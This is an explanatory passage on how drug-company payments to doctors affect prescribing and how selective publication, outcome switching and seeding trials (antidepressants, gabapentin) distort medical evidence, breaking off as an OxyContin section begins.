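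Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, later found a similar pattern for cancer drugs that doctors administer themselves. Prescribing of the promoted drug rose by 4% in the year after a doctor received a payment. The increase began sharply in the month of the payment and faded within the year.

### Colleagues who received nothing

Meals are the most common payments, but most of the money goes to a few doctors as fees for speaking and consulting. *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks* (Agha and Zeltzer, 2019) examines whether these fees also affect the recipients' peers. It covers three new anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, from 2014 to 2016. These drugs cost more than $500 a month, many times the price of the older drug warfarin. Companies spent $103 million on payments to promote them.

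The researchers counted two doctors as colleagues if they had shared at least 11 Medicare patients in 2013, before the study period began. They then tracked each doctor's prescribing as that doctor or a colleague received payments.

| Payment in a given quarter | Extra patients on the drug per quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Food for the doctor | 0.06 | 5% |
| Speaking or consulting fee for the doctor | 0.37 | 6% |
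| Speaking or consulting fee for a colleague | 0.02 | 1.8% |

The patient counts look small partly because the data cover only some of each doctor's patients. The researchers estimate that 0.37 patients in the data corresponds to about two across a whole practice. The effect on each colleague is about a twentieth of the effect on the paid doctor, but doctors who received fees had 62 colleagues on average. Together, those colleagues added more than three times as many patients as the paid doctor did. Companies seem to choose recipients with this in mind, since the fees went disproportionately to specialists with many connections.

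Agha and Zeltzer estimated that payments of all kinds raised annual US spending on the new anticoagulants from $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion by the end of 2016. About a quarter of the increase came from prescribing by colleagues of the paid doctors.

Colleagues who shared more patients with the paid doctor increased their prescribing more. The effect was about as large when the two doctors worked in different practices, which suggests that doctors were copying what they saw in shared patients' prescriptions and not only listening to a paid colleague's advice. But some of the increase may not be due to persuasion, because a family doctor who renews a prescription that a paid cardiologist started also counts as a colleague prescribing more. Only 8% to 10% of the effect of payments came from patients who had taken no anticoagulant in the previous year.

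The design is also weaker than that of Carey, Lieber and Miller in one respect. Doctors who received payments, and their colleagues, were already increasing their use of the drugs before the first payment. Agha and Zeltzer subtracted that trend and found that use grew faster after the first payment. This result depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line, which is uncertain for a new drug. The gap kept widening in later quarters, but most recipients were still getting new payments, so the study does not show how long the effect of one payment lasts.

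### Whether patients received better drugs

Extra prescribing could help patients if the promoted drugs are better or if more of the right people receive them. Carey, Lieber and Miller checked whether payments changed the quality of prescribing for statins, antipsychotics and one class of blood pressure drugs. They scored each drug using clinical trial results, such as how far a statin lowers cholesterol, and averaged the scores of the drugs each doctor prescribed. They found that payments brought no meaningful improvement, and they could rule out an average decline larger than 0.007 standard deviations, which is negligible.

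A single score for each drug does not show whether a particular patient needed the drug, and the score can be too high if the manufacturer withheld unfavourable trials. It also ignores price, so two equally effective statins get the same score even if one costs seven times as much.

Carey, Lieber and Miller tested whether payments made doctors loyal to a brand at the patient's expense. Five major drugs lost patent protection during their study, and doctors who had received payments switched patients to the generic versions as quickly as other doctors did. This is reassuring, but the test was weak because pharmacists can often substitute a generic themselves and companies had cut most of their payments by then. By contrast, an earlier study by Engelberg, Parsons and Tefft found that payments shifted prescribing from generics to branded versions of the same drug. It used doctors' distance from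 company headquarters to predict who would receive payments.

Agha and Zeltzer came closer to measuring whether the right patients got the drugs. They studied anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Doctors prescribing these drugs must weigh their benefit against the risk of serious bleeding. Each quarter with a food payment raised prescribing by 1.7% among both patients at high risk of bleeding and those at low risk. If sales representatives were teaching doctors to follow guidelines, prescribing to the high-risk patients should have fallen. The choice of patients also did not improve when measured by a separate score for the expected benefit of treatment.

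Carey, Daly and Li studied cancer drugs and found that payments led doctors to start treating patients who had a lower expected risk of death. Spending rose, but survival did not improve. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications*, a cross-sectional study of 667,278 doctors, found that those who received payments were more likely to prescribe expensive drugs of uncertain benefit. Some of these drugs combined two existing medicines in one pill, and their only advantage might be convenience.

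### Gratitude, information or a reminder

A sponsored lunch could affect prescribing in several ways. The doctor may feel obliged to return the favour, a tendency psychologists call reciprocity. The representative may tell the doctor something useful about the drug. Or the visit may simply make the doctor think of the drug when the next suitable patient arrives.

The evidence is mixed on whether bigger gifts have bigger effects, as one might expect if reciprocity were the main cause. DeJong and colleagues found higher prescribing after costlier meals, but Carey, Lieber and Miller found that small payments had about the same effect as the full range of payments. An abstract on the American College of Physicians website, which appears to describe the same four-drug research as DeJong's, gives odds ratios of 1.20 to 2.03 for doctors who received honoraria averaging $1,065, almost the same range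 as for one meal. These results do not rule out reciprocity, since people may feel obliged to return even a small favour.

Agha and Zeltzer found that doctors who accepted food from one anticoagulant maker also prescribed more of its competitors' new anticoagulants, which a doctor who wanted to repay the company would have no reason to do. Speaking and consulting fees instead reduced prescribing of each rival drug by about a third as much as they increased prescribing of the payer's own. Loyalty is a more plausible explanation for the effect of fees than for that of meals, because a doctor who receives fees has income and a professional reputation tied to the drug.

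Older research also suggests that larger favours work differently from lunches. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a systematic review, found no significant link between attending sponsored lunches or dinners and asking a hospital to stock the company's drug. Doctors who had received money to attend symposia or do research did make more such requests. The review also describes doctors who prescribed two of a company's drugs about three times as often after attending its all-expenses-paid symposium, while insisting that the trip had not affected them. They may also have learned about the drugs there, so the increase cannot be attributed to gratitude alone.

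The increase in rival prescriptions fits the idea that meals convey information. A representative who explains why a new anticoagulant is easier to manage than warfarin also makes the case for similar drugs. But a doctor who had learned that a drug was better would presumably still know it a year later, yet the effect Carey, Lieber and Miller measured had disappeared by then. Better information should also have helped doctors choose patients better, but Agha and Zeltzer did not find this.

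If meetings with sales representatives influence doctors by informing them, the first meeting should have the largest effect, but studies disagree on whether it does. Brax and colleagues describe research on general practitioners in which the first sales visit had a large effect on which drug they preferred, the second a smaller one and the third no significant effect. Agha and Zeltzer found that a doctor's first recorded payment had a slightly smaller effect than later ones. The answer may depend on how long the drug has been on the market. Carey, Lieber and Miller cite a marketing study that found that promotion mainly informs doctors for the first 6 to 14 months after launch and mainly persuades them after that.

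Most of the evidence on meals fits the idea that they simply remind doctors of the drug. This would explain why prescribing rises at once, why the increase fades without further contact and why an inexpensive lunch is enough. It could also explain why prescriptions for rival drugs rise, if the visit made doctors think more often about the condition. But gratitude fades too, and a lunch usually comes with a sales talk, so either could explain some of the same evidence. None of these studies assigned meals at random, and Larkin's study of academic hospitals could not separate the effect of gifts from that of visits.

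An experiment could separate the effects of gratitude, reminders and information by randomly assigning practices to a sales talk with lunch, the same talk without lunch, lunch without a talk, or a card showing only the drug's name. If gratitude drives prescribing, lunch alone should raise it. If a reminder is enough, the card should work nearly as well as the talk. Any effect of information should appear only in practices that get a talk, and it should last and mostly involve patients who need the drug. A company that sells two drugs could also discuss only one over lunch. Gratitude towards the company should then increase prescriptions of both.

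### When a meal might help patients

Some effective drugs reach too few people. Patients may refuse a drug because it is expensive, and doctors may forget to offer it or underestimate its benefits. A meal sponsored by the drug's maker could partly correct this by increasing prescribing, even if the company's only aim is to sell more.

In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) tested this argument with a model of the statin market. They studied about 12,250 cardiologists who treated Medicare patients in 2011 and 2012. Two branded statins, Pfizer's Lipitor and AstraZeneca's Crestor, cost patients about seven times as much as generic statins in 2011. About two-thirds of the cardiologists had accepted a meal from at least one of the two companies.

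In the raw data, cardiologists who accepted a company's meals prescribed slightly less of its drug than those who did not. Grennan and colleagues concluded that companies were directing meals at doctors who would otherwise have prescribed unusually little. Simply comparing doctors who accept meals with those who don't can therefore hide an effect of the meals as well as exaggerate it.

To estimate the effect of meals on prescribing, the researchers used the conflict-of-interest policies of academic medical centres, the kind Larkin studied. Companies organise their sales forces by region, so a strict policy at a large centre makes the whole area less attractive to them. Independent cardiologists nearby receive fewer meals even though the policy does not apply to them. The researchers compared independent cardiologists in areas with strict and lax centres, and attributed the remaining difference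 in prescribing to the meals.

By this method, an ongoing relationship that included meals raised the average cardiologist's prescribing of the promoted statin by about a third. The increase was 54% among doctors whom companies fed and 8% among the rest. These figures are much larger than the 2% that Carey, Lieber and Miller found, partly because they compare a whole relationship with none. They are also less certain. Carey, Lieber and Miller report that an earlier version of the paper put the effect at 73%.

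The model then describes how attractive a statin is to the doctor and patient who choose it:

*appeal = the drug's perceived quality − the weight given to price × what the patient pays + the effect of meals + decision error*

Decision error covers anything that makes doctors prescribe more or less than would be best for patients. In the model, both decision error and meals change which drug doctors choose but not how much good the drug does. If doctors prescribe too few statins, the error is negative and a meal can cancel part of it.

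When Grennan and colleagues used the model to simulate a ban on meals in 2011, statins' share of the cardiovascular market fell from 15.7% to 15.0%. Without meals, but with patients paying only what the drugs cost to make and distribute, the share would have been 16.3%. Meals therefore offset about half of the shortfall in statin use caused by high prices. This was an expensive way to increase use, because about 42% of the additional branded prescriptions replaced generic statins rather than going to patients who would otherwise have had no statin.

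Whether patients gained overall depends on the decision error. If the error was zero, meals enriched the companies and left patients and insurers worse off. To find a more realistic figure, the researchers compared what patients seemed willing to pay for statins with the value of the extra years of life that clinical studies attribute to the drugs. The extra years were worth much more, which the researchers took as evidence that doctors were prescribing far too few statins. On that assumption, meals benefited patients, and a ban would have caused a loss slightly more than half as large as the gain from the arrival of generic Lipitor.

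The result depends on two assumptions that are hard to check. The first is that a strict academic centre affects neighbouring doctors' prescribing only by reducing the meals they receive. The researchers controlled for many features of doctors and regions, but Agha and Zeltzer's findings suggest another route. If cardiologists at the centre stop prescribing Crestor, colleagues who share their patients may stop too, and the estimated effect of meals would wrongly include that change.

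The model also assumes that the gap between the value of extra life and patients' willingness to pay is a mistake. Some patients may have good reasons to decline a statin, such as side effects or a dislike of taking a pill every day. The main version of the model applies the same decision error to every doctor and every statin, so it cannot show whether meals led doctors to prescribe statins to the patients who had the most to gain.

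Even if both assumptions hold, statins are an unusually favourable example. They are effective, and cardiologists' guidelines implied that 24% more use would be appropriate. Under the same model, extra prescriptions would be a harm where doctors already prescribe too much, as they did with opioids. The model also compares meals with no promotion, but a health system could instead try to increase statin use by promoting the generics.

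## Drug trials that sponsors published, rewrote or withheld

Doctors who refuse sales visits and free meals still read medical journals, where many of the trials are paid for by drug companies. Selective publication of those trials can mislead doctors even when every article is accurate. To measure the distortion, researchers need a list of every trial a company ran, drawn up before anyone knew the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps such a list for drugs that companies want to sell in the United States.

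### What became of 74 antidepressant trials

A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. It must specify in advance how it will analyze the data and which measure, called the primary outcome, will determine whether the trial succeeded. It later submits the raw data, and the agency's statisticians check the results. The FDA therefore has a record of failed trials even if the company never publishes them in a journal.

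Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with journal articles on 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The "questionable" trials in the table include some that missed their primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
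|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journal articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them as positive, a success rate of 94%. The FDA's figure was 51%. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the trial had missed its primary outcome and the article presented a more favourable result as the main one. Nine left out the failed outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence.

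Turner and colleagues also measured how much better the drugs looked in print. They used the effect size, the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' scores vary. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. If the standard deviation on a depression scale were 8 points, the drugs' advantage over placebo would be about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 points in the journals.

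Unpublished trials account for somewhat more of this gap than rewritten ones. In the FDA's analysis, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished trials 0.15. Omitting the unpublished trials therefore raised the average effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles presented the published trials raised it to 0.41.

The antidepressants beat placebo even in the full data, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% depending on the drug, which could also mislead a doctor choosing among them.

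The comparison cannot show whether companies never submitted the unfavourable results or journals turned them down. Trial size does not explain the pattern, since the typical unpublished trial had 146 patients and the typical published one had 153.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47%) appeared with their true result, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the later paper's count. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation of 0.05, half the 0.10 for the older drugs. As a share of the effect in the FDA's data, the inflation fell less, from 32%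 to about 21%, because the newer drugs did less well against placebo. When the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation vanished, but this also excluded many of the unsuccessful doses.

The improvement was uneven. Journal articles correctly reported all five unfavourable trials of the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, but only two of the ten unfavourable trials of the other two. For vilazodone, one of those other two, journals published the two positive trials but not the five negative ones, so its effect appeared to be 0.28 when it was 0.16 in the FDA's data.

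The manufacturer of desvenlafaxine left one negative trial unpublished and combined two others in a single article. The article used a different method than planned to handle patients who dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. Its abstract featured that result, but the article didn't report that each trial had failed on its own until the fifth page of the results section. Using the FDA's figures, Turner and colleagues calculated a combined effect of 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

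### The best three of twenty

A company can make a drug that does nothing look beneficial. Suppose it runs 20 honest trials of such a drug, each with 50 patients on the drug and 50 on placebo. The true effect is zero, but one group will usually do a little better by luck. With groups of this size, the typical error in the effect size (the standard error) is 0.2.

In a typical set of 20 such trials, the ten more favourable results would be about 0.37, 0.28, 0.23, 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.09, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01. The other ten would be roughly the same numbers with a minus sign, so the average of all 20 is zero. The company publishes the first three and withholds the rest.

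The three published articles describe real patients and report correct numbers. Their results average 0.29, nearly as large as the effect of the older antidepressants in the FDA's data. None of the three is statistically significant alone, but together they are. A reader would calculate that a drug with no effect would produce an average this far from zero only about 1% of the time. That calculation would be right if the company had run only three trials.

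If the reader knows how many trials the company ran, the error can be corrected. The best three of 20 results will on average be about 1.47 standard errors above the truth through luck alone, which here is 0.29. A better estimate is therefore:

*true effect = average in print − the luck expected in the best three of all the trials run*

The same three articles support very different conclusions depending on how many trials the company ran.

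| Trials the company ran | Luck expected in the best three | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0 |

The correction assumes that the trials are the same size and that the company published the best ones. It is also less precise than an average of all 20 results, so it would still be better to see the missing trials. But even without them, knowing how many trials were run is enough to show that apparently strong evidence is no evidence.

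The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who later co-wrote the 2008 antidepressant study, named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes the worst case Rosenthal imagined, in which journals contain only the 5% of trials that look positive by chance while the other 95% sit in researchers' drawers.

### A propagandist who shares only genuine results

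A company can also mislead people this way without running its own trials, by selecting from other people's. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of this tactic, based on the American tobacco industry. In 1954 the industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking.

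In the model, a group of scientists compares two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists do not know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it on a fixed number of patients, and all the scientists update their beliefs from their own results and their neighbours'.

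A separate group of policymakers starts out sceptical of B. They run no tests, but each listens to some of the scientists. A propagandist who wants them to reject B sees every scientist's results and forwards to them only those in which B did badly. A company promoting an inferior drug could use the same method to win acceptance for a treatment rather than to block one.

The policymakers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. If B worked for *s* of *n* patients, the rule is:

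*new odds that B is better = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(2s − n)*

A test in which B worked for four of ten patients multiplies the odds that B is better by about 0.67. A policymaker who gave B a 50% chance of being better would lower that to 40% after one such report and to about 12% after five. The propagandist could easily find these reports. Even though B is better, it will work for fewer than five patients in about 26% of ten-patient tests, so 20 scientists would produce around five misleading results each round.

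In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. According to Weatherall and colleagues, the scientists' reports on average raise a policymaker's confidence in B, and the propagandist's reports lower it. The stronger influence prevails if the process lasts long enough, so a long scientific debate helps the propagandist whenever the propagandist's influence is stronger.

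Policymakers did better when they listened to more of the scientists. Adding scientists to the field did not help if policymakers still listened to the same number, and it often made their beliefs worse, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to share.

Small studies help the propagandist because luck affects them more. If B works 55% of the time, it will look worse than A in about 26% of tests with ten patients, 13% of tests with 100 and fewer than one in a thousand tests with 1,000. The researchers also gave the scientists a fixed total of 100 patients per round and varied the number of studies those patients were split into. The policymakers' beliefs got worse as the studies got smaller when a propagandist was involved. Otherwise the split made little difference, since many small studies contain as much information as a few large ones.

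The same applies to a propagandist who runs experiments and publishes only the convenient ones, as a drug company can. One study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly give the propagandist nothing to publish. If the same patients were split into 1,000 studies of one patient each, about 450 would be failures, and publishing only those would make it look as if B never worked. No journal would print such a one-patient trial, but for the same reason the propagandist prefers the smallest studies that readers will accept.

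Weatherall and colleagues argue that sharing other people's results is often more effective than producing biased research, particularly in a large field with small studies. It is cheaper, and nobody can dismiss the results because of who paid for them. OxyContin's marketers, for example, made heavy use of a short letter on addiction that its authors had written for another purpose.

The model has limits as evidence about real people. Its policymakers count some results twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist, although removing the double counting weakened the propagandist without changing the general pattern. More importantly, they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the numbers they receive but ignore the propagandist's selection of what to report. A policymaker who corrected for this selection, as in the 20-trial example, would be harder to fool. The researchers suggest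 this as a possible defence, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave people permanently divided.

The antidepressant trials fit the model's prediction about study size. The typical trial of a newer drug had about 440 patients, three times as many as the typical trial of an older drug, and journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effects less. But the rules on reporting trials also changed between the two periods, so trial size may not explain the difference.

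### How gabapentin's makers managed the results

The antidepressant studies show that unfavourable trials disappeared, but not why. Court documents explain why for one drug, gabapentin (Neurontin), an epilepsy treatment from Parke-Davis, which Pfizer acquired in 2000. In *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) examined more than 20,000 pages of internal papers on its use for migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain, all off-label uses when the company made its plans.

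The company's planners compared two ways to increase sales for each use. The company could run trials to win FDA approval (an "indication strategy"), or run trials and spread the results through medical journals without seeking approval (a "publication strategy"). For migraine, a 1996 assessment recommended the publication strategy, with the results to appear "if positive". According to the assessment, approval would come too close to the end of the drug's patent to be worth pursuing.

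Of the 21 company trials the researchers identified, eight were never published, including all six for one type of pain. The company delayed others. A trial in patients with painful nerve damage from diabetes ended in 1999, and an internal report in February 2000 recorded that it had failed. A senior marketing manager wrote that the marketing side was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". The company first submitted an article in 2002, and two journals rejected it. The results appeared in 2003 only as part of a review that pooled five company trials and claimed an overall benefit. The published review did not mention the medical writing firm that had drafted it. Another failed trial appeared in full in 2008, nearly seven years after the company knew the result.

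The company also changed which outcome a trial reported. Trials usually measure many things, such as average pain, worst pain, sleep and quality of life. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to improve each of ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that it appears to improve at least one is about 40%. Researchers name a primary outcome in advance so that they cannot choose the lucky one later. A company that changes the outcome after seeing the data can select a favorable result from a single trial, whereas the company in the earlier example had to select from several trials.

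In 2009, Vedula and others compared the gabapentin protocols (the plans written before each trial) with the published articles. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that the primary outcome in the article differed from the planned one in eight of 12 published trials. Of the 28 primary outcomes in the articles, 12 were new. Readers could not have noticed these changes without the protocols, which became public only through the lawsuits.

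Company staff openly discussed among themselves how to present trial results. In an email exchange about a trial led by a Dr. Serpell, with the subject line "spinning Serpell", one participant asked how to make the combined data "sound better than it looks on the graphs". Vedula and colleagues judged that eight of the 12 published reports contained spin, such as conclusions that did not match the findings or long explanations of why an unfavourable result did not count. Trials with significant results also tended to appear in journals with more readers, though journals' preferences may partly explain that.

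One of these researchers had been an expert witness for the consumers and insurers suing Pfizer, and two others worked for a law firm. Pfizer objected to the 2009 analysis because of these ties and denied trying to mislead doctors, according to ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*. Judgements about spin are open to dispute, but comparing two documents shows that outcomes were changed, and the emails are in the company's own words.

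The effect on prescribing is harder to establish. US sales of Neurontin grew from $93 million in 1995 to nearly $3 billion in 2004, with most of the increase coming from off-label uses, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF 2009). The company was also paying for sales visits, courses and speakers during those years, and Vedula and colleagues say nobody can tell how much the articles contributed. The company's trainers evidently thought the articles mattered, because they told its medical liaison staff that "nothing gets a doc more interested in a drug than a study".

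### A trial run to get doctors prescribing

A trial can also promote a drug before producing any results, because participating doctors have to prescribe the drug. Researchers call a study run mainly for this purpose a seeding trial. Parke-Davis ran one for gabapentin, called STEPS, in the mid-1990s. Its stated aim was to test the drug's safety and find the best dose for epilepsy patients whose seizures other drugs did not fully control.

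The company recruited 772 doctors and 2,759 patients, fewer than four patients per doctor, according to Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study* (2011). A scientific trial would normally use fewer sites with more patients at each, since every site needs training and may measure things differently. Recruiting more doctors helps marketing because each one is a potential customer.

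MDedge's *Details of 'Unethical' Gabapentin Trial Revealed* describes the other flaws identified by researchers who had worked as consultants in the lawsuits. The trial had no comparison group, and both doctors and patients knew which drug they were using. Rigid rules for raising the dose led to the exclusion of 87% of patients. One hospital's ethics board rejected the study twice because its measures were too vague to support any scientific conclusion. Sales representatives recorded patient data and attended appointments, where they promoted gabapentin and discouraged the use of a rival drug, lamotrigine.

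The company's marketing department tracked what each participating doctor prescribed, without telling them. Prescriptions for Neurontin rose by 38% after the doctors attended an introductory briefing, and the average dose rose by 10%. The company found no increase among neurologists who were not in the trial.

A general rise in the drug's popularity is therefore unlikely to explain the 38%. But the participating doctors may already have been more interested in the drug than other neurologists. Some of the additional prescriptions may also have been for the trial's own patients, and the trial's instructions partly explain the higher dose. So the 38% figure does not measure how much the doctors' habits changed outside the trial.

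The company counted the trial as a success before any findings had been reported. A June 1996 memo from its epilepsy marketing team noted that the participating doctors were increasing their use of the drug. The trial later produced two journal articles, both generally favourable.

Nobody knows how common seeding trials are, because sponsors conceal their purpose and outsiders usually learn of it only through lawsuits. *Clinical drug trials in general practice*, a review of Norwegian trial protocols, identifies one suspected case from its design alone. About 400 family doctors each enrolled a few patients in a trial of esomeprazole, an expensive new drug for stomach acid, when several similar drugs were already on the market. The review argues that the trial had more doctors than the science seemed to need and that its design favoured the drug. These features are grounds for suspicion, but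 proving the sponsor's motive would require internal documents.

### How often sponsored trials favour the sponsor

Gabapentin and the antidepressants could be unusual, so researchers also compare industry-funded trials with others across medicine. One review of 48 papers was produced for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, it found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a product worked and to conclude that it was beneficial, and less likely to find harms. Lundh and colleagues' 2017 version combined 75 comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that its results were much the same as those of earlier reviews.

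More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials that find a benefit probably attract more citations, so both percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

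These comparisons do not show that sponsors distort their results, because an honest company could also have a higher success rate than a public funder. A company has good reason to drop a weak drug early and pay for large trials only of drugs it expects to succeed, whereas a public funder may test a treatment because doctors are unsure about it. The antidepressant studies avoid this problem by comparing two accounts of the same trials, and they show that part of the difference arises after the trials ended.

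Sponsors can also influence results by choosing which research to fund. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of drugs meant to prevent heart failure. Some researchers found that the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, but others later found that they substantially increased deaths. Companies had paid for the heartbeat studies but not the studies of deaths. The heartbeat researchers could have been entirely honest and published every trial without revealing the danger.

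### Whether doctors should discount sponsored trials

If sponsored trials exaggerate benefits, a careful reader might trust them less. Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors do this in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains the design. The researchers invented three drugs, for cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and wrote summaries of made-up trials of high, medium or low quality. Each summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or had no funding statement. Each of 269 internists read three summaries, which together covered all three quality levels and all three funding versions.

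The doctors recognised the differences in quality and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in better trials. But they gave industry-funded trials less credit than other trials of the same quality. MDedge reports that willingness to prescribe was 32% lower for an industry-funded trial than for one with no funding statement. This is a fall in the odds, so a 50% chance of prescribing the drug would fall to about 40%. A drop in quality from medium to low reduced willingness by 36%, slightly more than the industry label did. The trade magazine MM+M reports that the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug when its trial was funded by industry as when it was funded by the NIH.

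The random assignment shows that the label caused the difference in answers, but doctors may not react the same way at work. Those in the study knew that the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding, so some may have given the answer a careful doctor is supposed to give.

Two later experiments did not find the same effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, a 2019 randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that the funding statement made no detectable difference to how reliable or relevant they judged a trial of a fictitious drug, even though many were critical of the industry. Psychiatrists who saw sales representatives or received company funding found the trial more credible than others did. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial among general practitioners, also found no evidence of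 a large effect on their confidence. Doctors may therefore discount sponsored research less than Kesselheim's result suggests. Researchers have since given language models similar summaries.

Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned by their finding. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility". The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, took a similar position. If doctors ignore good evidence because a company paid for it, patients may miss effective treatments, and companies have less reason to pay for rigorous trials.

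In *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), published on NEJM's website, a doctor defended the sceptics. A summary, or even a full article, cannot include every decision behind a trial. The article would still describe a large, randomised, blinded study even if the company had compared its drug with a weak rival, replaced the primary outcome or left other trials unpublished. The Incidental Economist adds that discounting industry-funded trials can be rational for this reason, but nobody knows how large the discount should be or how much less biased other funders are.

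The defenders are right that the funding statement contains information missing from the description of the trial. In the example of the 20 trials, the three published articles could all describe well-conducted trials. A reader who judged them only by their quality would accept a useless drug, while one who suspected the company of withholding other trials would not.

But it would be a mistake to discount every sponsored trial by the same amount. For the older antidepressants, matching the FDA's data would have meant reducing the published effects by about a quarter on average, and by anywhere from about 10% to 41% for individual drugs. Selective publication also matters less for large trials. With 5,000 patients in each group instead of 50, the luckiest of 20 trials of a useless drug would show an effect of only about 0.04. Size does not help if the comparison drug was weak or the outcome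 was the wrong one, as with the heart drugs, but readers who know enough about the disease can check those choices. The discount should therefore be smallest for a large trial whose sponsor published its plan in advance and followed it. The doctors in Kesselheim's study could not make this distinction, because the summaries left out whether such a plan existed.

### Trial registration and its enforcement

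Public trial registers give readers some of the information that was once available only to the FDA. The sponsor records the trial and its primary outcome before enrolling patients, so others can later see whether the results are missing or the outcome has changed. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but many sponsors did not use it at first. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The following year registrations rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post basic results, whether or not a journal published them.

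Trial registration is especially useful for off-label uses. The FDA reviews the trials behind an approval, but if a company never seeks approval for a use, there may be no official review to compare with the journals. Gabapentin's makers planned their publication strategy in the 1990s, when no public register would have revealed the unpublished trials.

Reporting has improved since these rules began, including for the newer antidepressants, and Turner and colleagues cite similar findings for heart and diabetes drugs and for trials in children. All 22 of the newer antidepressant trials with a registry number were published, although two appeared only in the misleading combined article about desvenlafaxine. None of the six unpublished trials had a number. This fits the idea that registration discourages companies from hiding trials, but the unregistered trials may simply have been older, from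 a time when companies felt freer to withhold results. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants could also have changed companies' behaviour without any new rules.

Compliance was still poor when the follow-up study appeared in January 2022. By then, the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines under the 2007 law uncollected, which Turner and colleagues attribute to a lack of political will. Many journals that claimed to require advance registration still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. One study of trials of drugs and other treatments for depression found that proper registration and reporting had become more common but were still very rare years after they became compulsory.

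The plans for influential industry-funded trials are now public more often than the data. Among the 409 highly cited trials from 2019 to 2022, the full protocol was available for 88% and the statistical analysis plan for 82%. Readers can use these documents to detect changed outcomes, which took a lawsuit to uncover in gabapentin's case. Data were openly available for only five of the trials, so outsiders could rarely check the analysis itself.

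Trial registers do not change what journals print, so a doctor who reads only the journal article will not see the unpublished trials. Turner and colleagues favour a system called Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the question and methods before the trial begins and provisionally decides whether to publish on that basis alone. Neither the sponsor nor the editor can then reject the article because the drug failed. By late 2021, more than 300 journals in various fields offered Registered Reports, but few major medical journals did.

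## The marketing of OxyContin

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma, owned by the Sackler family, began selling in the United States in January 1996. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, resembles morphine, and doctors had prescribed it in weaker tablets for decades. The new tablet released the drug slowly over 12 hours, so it could contain a much larger dose. Crushing or dissolving the tablet released the whole dose at once.

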